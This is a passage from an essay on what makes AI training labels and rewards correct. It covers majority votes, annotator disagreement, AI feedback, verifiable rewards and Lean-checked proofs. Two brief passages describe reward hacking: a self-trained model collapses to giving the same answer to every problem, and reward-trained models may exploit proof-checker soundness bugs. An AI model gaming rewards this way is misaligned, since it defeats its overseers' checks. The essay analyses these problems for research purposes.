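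If five judges are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 84 percent of the time. If they are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right 32 percent of the time. Larger groups make the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. With 101 judges, the majority is almost certain to be right if each judge is right 70 percent of the time, but has about a 2 percent chance of being right if each is right 40 percent of the time.

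On the brain question, 70 percent of possible annotators choose the myth, so a randomly chosen annotator has a 30 percent chance of being right. A majority of five will be right about 16 percent of the time, and less often with more annotators.

Judges' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose judges are still right 70 percent of the time overall, but on a fifth of the questions they have all learned the same myth and are all wrong. On the rest, each is independently right 87.5 percent of the time. A majority of five is then right about 79 percent of the time, and adding judges cannot raise this above 80 percent. People who read the same magazines and websites can easily share errors like this.

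A majority of independent judges can also be much more predictable than any one of them. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4 percent agreement as a practical upper limit for a model that predicts the experts' preferences. But each label was the majority vote of three experts. If each expert independently favoured the better report 83 percent of the time, any two would agree about 72 percent of the time, but a model that always identified the better report would match the majority about 92 percent of the time, far above the supposed limit. This calculation would not apply if the experts disagreed because they used different standards.

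When judges differ in reliability, the best way to combine their independent votes is to weight each by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p is the probability that the judge is right. A neurologist who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of about 2.9, and an annotator who is right 60 percent of the time gets about 0.4, so the neurologist outweighs seven such annotators. An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so her vote counts in favour of the other answer. To set these weights, a developer needs some questions whose answers she has established in another way.

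Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct before anyone votes and that votes are evidence of which one it is. If the majority's choice were correct because the majority chose it, every majority would be right and the accuracy of individual judges would not matter. So a defender of the strict agreement view can't use the theorem to explain why majorities deserve trust.

### The case for keeping every label

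Perspectivists want developers to keep each annotator's label instead of reducing the labels to one verdict. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's "crowd truth" approach is an early example. Jafari and colleagues describe its premise as the idea that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and that merging the labels loses that information. Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should treat human label variation as a signal. She later argued with Xu and Santosh that this variation is valuable in itself because it embodies the plurality of human values.

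Xu and colleagues recommend that developers publish individual labels, choose annotators to reflect the population a model will serve, and collect ratings and written comments as well as comparisons. When a system must give a single decision, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions.

Mitchell Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning" is one way a developer could use such labels. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, the method models each annotator and lets whoever runs the system decide how much weight each demographic group gets. A forum for a religious minority could give members of that minority more say over what counts as hateful towards them. The developer still chooses the jury, but now does so explicitly.

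A critic can object that perspectivism treats factual errors as perspectives. If all ten labels on the brain question are worth keeping, "about 10 percent" seems to become the perspective of seven people, and a model that reproduces the range of opinion will give that false answer 70 percent of the time. A jury chosen to represent the public would give the same result.

Perspectivists reply that their approach applies only where disagreement is legitimate. Xu and colleagues explicitly distinguish such disagreement from annotation errors, which they define as labels given for invalid reasons. To cover the brain example, they would have to count a sincere belief in a myth as an invalid reason. That seems right, but the belief is an invalid reason because it is false and rests on bad sources, so perspectivists need facts about brains to decide which labels express a perspective.

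Developers can also keep a label without accepting it as correct. A developer who sees that annotators split seven to three knows that the question needs checking, which fits Price's view that disagreement is a reason to keep arguing. The factual view is therefore compatible with keeping every label as data. It conflicts with perspectivism only when someone treats every label on a factual question as equally right.

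### Factual, vague and evaluative questions

| View | Factual: what share of the brain do people use? | Vague: is this borderline post hateful or merely offensive? | Evaluative: should the speed limit be lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement view, read strictly | Whatever annotators approve, here "about 10 percent" | The label annotators agree on, if there is one | The position annotators approve |
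| Long-run view | "Virtually all", because better inquiry would settle on it | The label people would settle on after discussion, if any | The position that would survive evidence and reflection, if any |
| Factual view | "Virtually all", whatever anyone would say | Perhaps neither, if the meaning of "hateful" leaves the case open | Facts settle what a lower limit would do; whether it is worth it depends on whether there are facts about value |
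| Users' view | People hold the standard, but the answer is still false if it misdescribes the brain | The user's purpose can set the threshold | The people who act on the answer have to decide and defend it |

On a factual question, a developer should look for reliable annotators, even if they are unrepresentative. For example, ten neurologists would judge a factual question about the brain much better than a representative sample of the public would.

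Borderline posts are different because the word "hateful" may have no sharp threshold. Words get their meanings from how people use them, and competent speakers may apply this one with different thresholds. If there is no sharp threshold, a two-to-one vote is poor evidence that a borderline post is hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with a graded scale of harm, which would let annotators record that a post is near the boundary. A website can also set its own threshold, and moderators can then be wrong about whether a post crosses it, even if the threshold is partly arbitrary.

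For some evaluative requests, people's approval is close to being the standard of correctness. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had small groups of people in the UK write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted statements that the group might endorse. Bakker and colleagues contrast these statements, which have to fit the opinions of a particular group, with summaries of an article, whose accuracy depends on the facts in the article. When the team secretly left someone's opinion out of the drafting, that person was more likely to reject the resulting statement.

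If a group's members reject a statement, no panel of experts can show that it expresses their consensus, so a developer who used other annotators to judge consensus would be measuring the wrong thing. But a statement may also include a factual claim, such as one about how speed affects fuel consumption, and even the whole group's endorsement doesn't make that claim true.

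## Judging answers without human annotators

To train a model without human annotators, a developer can have another model choose the better answer, or she can use a check that involves no opinion, such as running a program or putting a proof through a proof checker. If the facts make an answer correct, the second method looks like the better replacement for annotators, but if agreement between people and models makes it correct, perhaps agreement among models could do the same.

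### A model in the annotator's place

In AI feedback, a model compares the answers. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested this method against human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They gave a language model instructions on what makes a good answer, followed by a prompt and two candidate answers, and asked it to reply "1" or "2" for the better one. They recorded the probability of each reply. Because models can favour an answer for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these averages instead of annotators' votes, and used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

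Suppose the judge compares the two answers about the brain. It gives "about 10 percent" a probability of 0.8 when that answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so the average is 0.7. The fitted reward gap is then $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, the same as for seven votes out of ten. The reward model would be the same whether the 0.7 came from ten people or from one machine's uncertainty.

Lee and colleagues had people evaluate the trained models. In 71 percent of comparisons, the evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model that had only imitated examples. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73 percent. In conversations that invited harmful replies, they rated 88 percent of the AI-feedback model's answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the human-feedback model. So although people still judged the results, a model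 could do the annotators' job about as well as they could, at least when the aim was to please other people.

### Training on a model's most common answer

Another method needs no separate judge. In *TTRL* (2025), Yuxin Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics problem many times. They treated its most common final answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that matched. A 7-billion-parameter model roughly tripled its accuracy on a set of American competition problems, although the training used no answer key.

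A small calculation shows how a model can improve this way. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems it gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 30 it is right 20 percent of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its accuracy at the start is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

Training towards the most common answer pushes accuracy towards 100 percent on the first group of problems and towards zero on the second. Overall accuracy rises from 48 to 70 percent, but the model now gives the wrong answer every time on 30 problems. As in Condorcet's theorem, following the majority helps only where the right answer was already the most common. Real training can do somewhat better, because what a model learns on one problem can carry over to another.

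The gains from training on majority answers may not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that this training worked well at first, but that accuracy collapsed suddenly when they continued. The model had learned an easier way to get the reward, ending every solution with the same answer whatever the problem. A model that answers "1" to everything always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward even though it is right only when the answer happens to be 1.

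### Errors that models share

A panel of different models would be a safer judge if the models made different mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

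Shashwat Goel and colleagues found something similar in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Those models are now old, but if the trend continued, a panel of today's best models would add less independent judgement than its size suggests. A strong model is unlikely to accept the 10 percent figure because many websites debunk it, so errors that nobody has debunked yet are more worrying.

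For this reason, a high rate of agreement among model judges is hard to interpret. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four models label 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They built pairs of better and worse answers from one judge's labels, then rebuilt them from the other judges' labels. About 92 percent of the pairs kept the same order and only 1.2 percent reversed.

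These judges, however, checked whether each answer was correct by comparing it with an expert's reference answer, and whether it had support by looking at the legal passages supplied with the question. Their high agreement may show that comparing two texts is fairly easy for models. It doesn't show how they would have done on the law alone, and all four would have agreed just as often if they had misread the reference answer in the same way.

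### Model judges and expert judges

Models are much worse judges when no one can supply a reference answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the choices with experts' labels for 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would average 50 percent with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

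The experts' labels are also opinions. Nobody has carried out both proposals in every pair to see which taught researchers more, and the 77 percent figure implies that people often disagree about which is better. The models' low scores show that they don't share the experts' judgement. To conclude that the models judge badly, we also have to assume that experts are fairly good at predicting which research will succeed.

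*IdeaTaste* (2026) raises the same difficulty for models that propose research. The benchmark gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across six models and more than 90,000 proposals, the match on ideas was 18 percent of the human level. A good idea that nobody else had would score nothing on this measure. But experts also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from models, and they rated the AI proposals that resembled no human paper lowest. This makes it less likely that those proposals contained opportunities people had missed, although the experts were again judging prospects, not results.

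### Whether agreement among models can make anything correct

Arai and Tsugawa extend their account to AI feedback, in which models evaluate and reinforce one another's outputs. "In this discursive space, no humans are present," they write. They ground correctness in preference feedback and the reward model built from it, and AI feedback supplies both without any people. Their account therefore seems to imply that models could make a sentence true by agreeing on it, though they don't say so outright.

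The collapsed model is a hard case for that position. It answers "1" to 7 × 8, its attempts all agree, and every one earns the reward. If feedback alone grounds correctness, that answer is correct within the model's own practice. Arai and Tsugawa could require a practice with several participants who challenge one another, but this helps only if some participant has a reason to object, and models that all miss the same error would not have one.

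They could also say that model judges get their authority only from people. This is true of most AI feedback. People write the judge's instructions and wrote most of the text it learned from, and a developer decides whether to keep the result. The judge is like an exam marker who follows a teacher's key, so people take part in the practice even though none of them judges the individual answers. Someone who doubts that models can be participants will find this description natural. But if people's authority can't make an answer true, neither can the authority a judge gets from them. For example, a judge that learned the 10 percent figure from people repeats their mistake.

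Models could perhaps settle what words mean by agreeing, as people do. If two software agents start using the tag "K7" for files that one of them has locked, their agreement gives the tag its meaning, but a file's tag is accurate only if one of them has locked that file.

Peirce was willing to let another species finish the inquiry after our extinction, so his long-run view gives no reason to exclude models. On his account, what matters is how they come to agree. Models that run experiments and give up claims that fail could take inquiry further. Training a model on its own majority answers can't, because it uses only what the model already tends to say.

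### Rewards from a test or a proof checker

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. The developer prepares three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 3, [5] should give 5, and [0, 7, 7] should give 7. The model writes eight programs, and a computer runs each one on the tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

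In a common form of training, the algorithm compares each program's reward with the average for the group. If three of the eight pass, the average is 0.375. Training then makes the three passing programs more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.375. The three passing programs might be these:

| How the program works | The three tests | Result for −4, −2 | Result for 6, 9 |
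|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from the first number and replaces it whenever a larger one appears | Passes | −2 (right) | 9 (right) |
| Starts from zero and replaces it whenever a larger number appears | Passes | 0 (wrong) | 9 (right) |
| Looks up the answers to the three test lists and returns 0 for anything else | Passes | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

All three programs earn the same reward, so training strengthens the two wrong ones as much as the right one. A fourth test with only negative numbers would catch both. But for any finite set of tests, some wrong program will pass them all, just as any finite set of sums is consistent with some rival rule.

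The developer could avoid this problem by asking for a proof that the program meets a specification for every possible list. She might specify that the result must be at least as large as every number in the list. A program that ignores minus signs and adds up all the numbers meets this specification, so a proof checker will rightly accept the proof, even though the program returns 6 for the list 3, 1, 2. The developer forgot to specify that the result must be one of the numbers in the list. Once she adds that requirement, only a correct program can pass, but she has to notice the omission herself.

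Answers to many scientific questions are checked against an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the key on nearly 90 percent of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the human solutions were wrong. It had in fact answered 49 of the 50 correctly. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, now uses the model to check his old papers for errors.

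A developer who used the original key as a reward would have trained the model away from the right answer on nearly a tenth of the problems. The fault extends beyond one set of questions. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that when physicists regraded models' answers to leading physics benchmarks, they found that the evaluations were broken and that models had come close to the maximum score. Raju's physicists accepted that their key had been wrong from the beginning because the calculations contained errors, rather than treating the key as settling what was correct.

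### Proved, accepted and understood

A proof checker has an advantage over an answer key because nobody has to know the proof in advance. Lean, the best-known checker in recent AI work, is a language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A program then verifies that every step follows from the axioms (the starting assumptions) and the steps before it.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means that it is mathematically well defined. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross.

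The committee relied on the computer to check the proof. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. In a November 25 statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

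The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The gap was like the forgotten clause about the largest number, except that it took specialists to see it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Similarly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's proof of an earlier result was narrower than its announcement had suggested.

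The Yang–Mills result was therefore proved before the experts accepted it. If the committee had taken until spring, physicists would have had to wait for its verdict, but the proof would have been just as valid. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version runs to 1,147 pages. Understanding it takes longer still, and the committee plans meetings to help the wider community do so. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Meanwhile, a physicist can accept the theorem because of the Lean check and the committee's report without being able to say why it is true.

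Mathematicians can also accept a result before a computer has checked its proof. They had long accepted the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Its original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of AI agents at a time, working under human direction, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Reading the code at one line per second without stopping would take more than 16 months. Mathematicians understand a good deal about the classification, but they didn't get that understanding from this code.

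How much a Lean check establishes depends on who wrote the code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, which is some evidence that checking helps. However, Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false, and models trained for reward may exploit such faults. Xena Project concludes that Lean code written by AI is an important signal, but only after some further tests, which in many cases nobody had yet carried out systematically.

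### A conference's response to papers that outrun their authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide what it wants from authors when a model can supply the proof. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. These people probably couldn't explain their results at the conference or answer basic questions about them.

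The organisers were also worried about the number of submissions. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and the papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission. The users' view would also hold the authors responsible.

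Under the most unusual rule, in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author is asked to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes, appearing on screen to explain the main ideas. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Authors may not use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof, so it doesn't help show that the theorem is true. Yet reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

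So STOC can reject a correct theorem. Only the standard for a place on the programme has changed. The committee still expects reviewers to check whether proofs are right, and allows them to use models for that, so a defender of the agreement view would be wrong to see this as a community changing its standard of correctness. If reviewers reject a valid algorithm because its author can't explain it, the algorithm will still meet its proven time bound. An author who learned the proof from a model last month could do well under the same rule, because the rule requires understanding, not discovery.

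### People chose the axioms

A pragmatist can reply that these checks are full of human decisions. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, used Lean to verify that a simple quantum field theory, one without interactions, satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. People designed Lean. People also wrote these axioms, and the earlier set they are a variant of, to capture what they meant by a quantum field theory. Arthur Jaffe, one of the axioms' two namesakes, also sat on the Yang–Mills committee, which decided which tests were strong enough. The pragmatist would conclude that a computer-checked proof is the product of very disciplined human agreement.

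All of that is true, but, as with the calculator, the people who made those decisions didn't choose the result. People invented the rules of chess and could have given the bishop other moves. But it follows from the rules they chose that a king and a single bishop can't force checkmate against a lone king, and this was true before any player noticed it.

The pragmatist may also say that what follows from a rule is just what the community accepts as following. But Lean had a soundness bug, which its developers repaired because it could let Lean accept proofs whose conclusions didn't follow from the axioms. If a statement followed whenever the community's checker accepted it, such a bug would have been impossible. The pragmatist can answer that the developers' judgement made it a bug, but it is hard to believe that they could have made the false conclusions follow from the axioms by deciding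 to leave the program alone.

The pragmatist has a stronger case about the specification. The committee could not use a checker to determine whether a formal definition captured what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. That depends on how physicists use the term and what they need the theory for, so a specialist community's judgement comes close to being the standard. Axioms can also leave a question open. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. Philosophers disagree about whether it still has a truth value. If it doesn't, mathematicians who adopt a new axiom to settle it are partly choosing the answer.

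### Questions that have no such check

Some questions have a factual answer that nobody can establish. A theory of quantum gravity would have to describe gravity at scales where quantum effects matter. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), the machines needed to observe those effects are far beyond present technology, so a model can produce a consistent theory that no experiment can test. Lean could verify that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the theory describes the universe correctly. If the experiment is never possible, correctness on the long-run view differs from correctness on the factual view.

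In other cases, answers can be checked, but too late for training. Researchers may know in five years which of two safety proposals was the better investment, but until then a developer who wants to reward good judgement has only experts' opinions. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra could solve 49 of 50 physics problems while a later model in the same series did no better than chance on *TASTE*. The contrast isn't proof, since the tests differ in many other ways, but developers have far more checkable calculations to train on than research proposals with known outcomes.

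A program can check part of a legal answer, such as whether a cited statute exists and is described accurately. But as Franzone and colleagues point out, legal answers rarely follow from deduction alone, because someone has to interpret the sources and weigh competing considerations. Much medical and financial advice is also only partly checkable, because the rest depends on what a particular person should risk.

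Only people can check answers to requests such as the retirement toast. A model judge could predict how the guests would react, but a developer who removes the annotators still needs another way to find out what the guests think.
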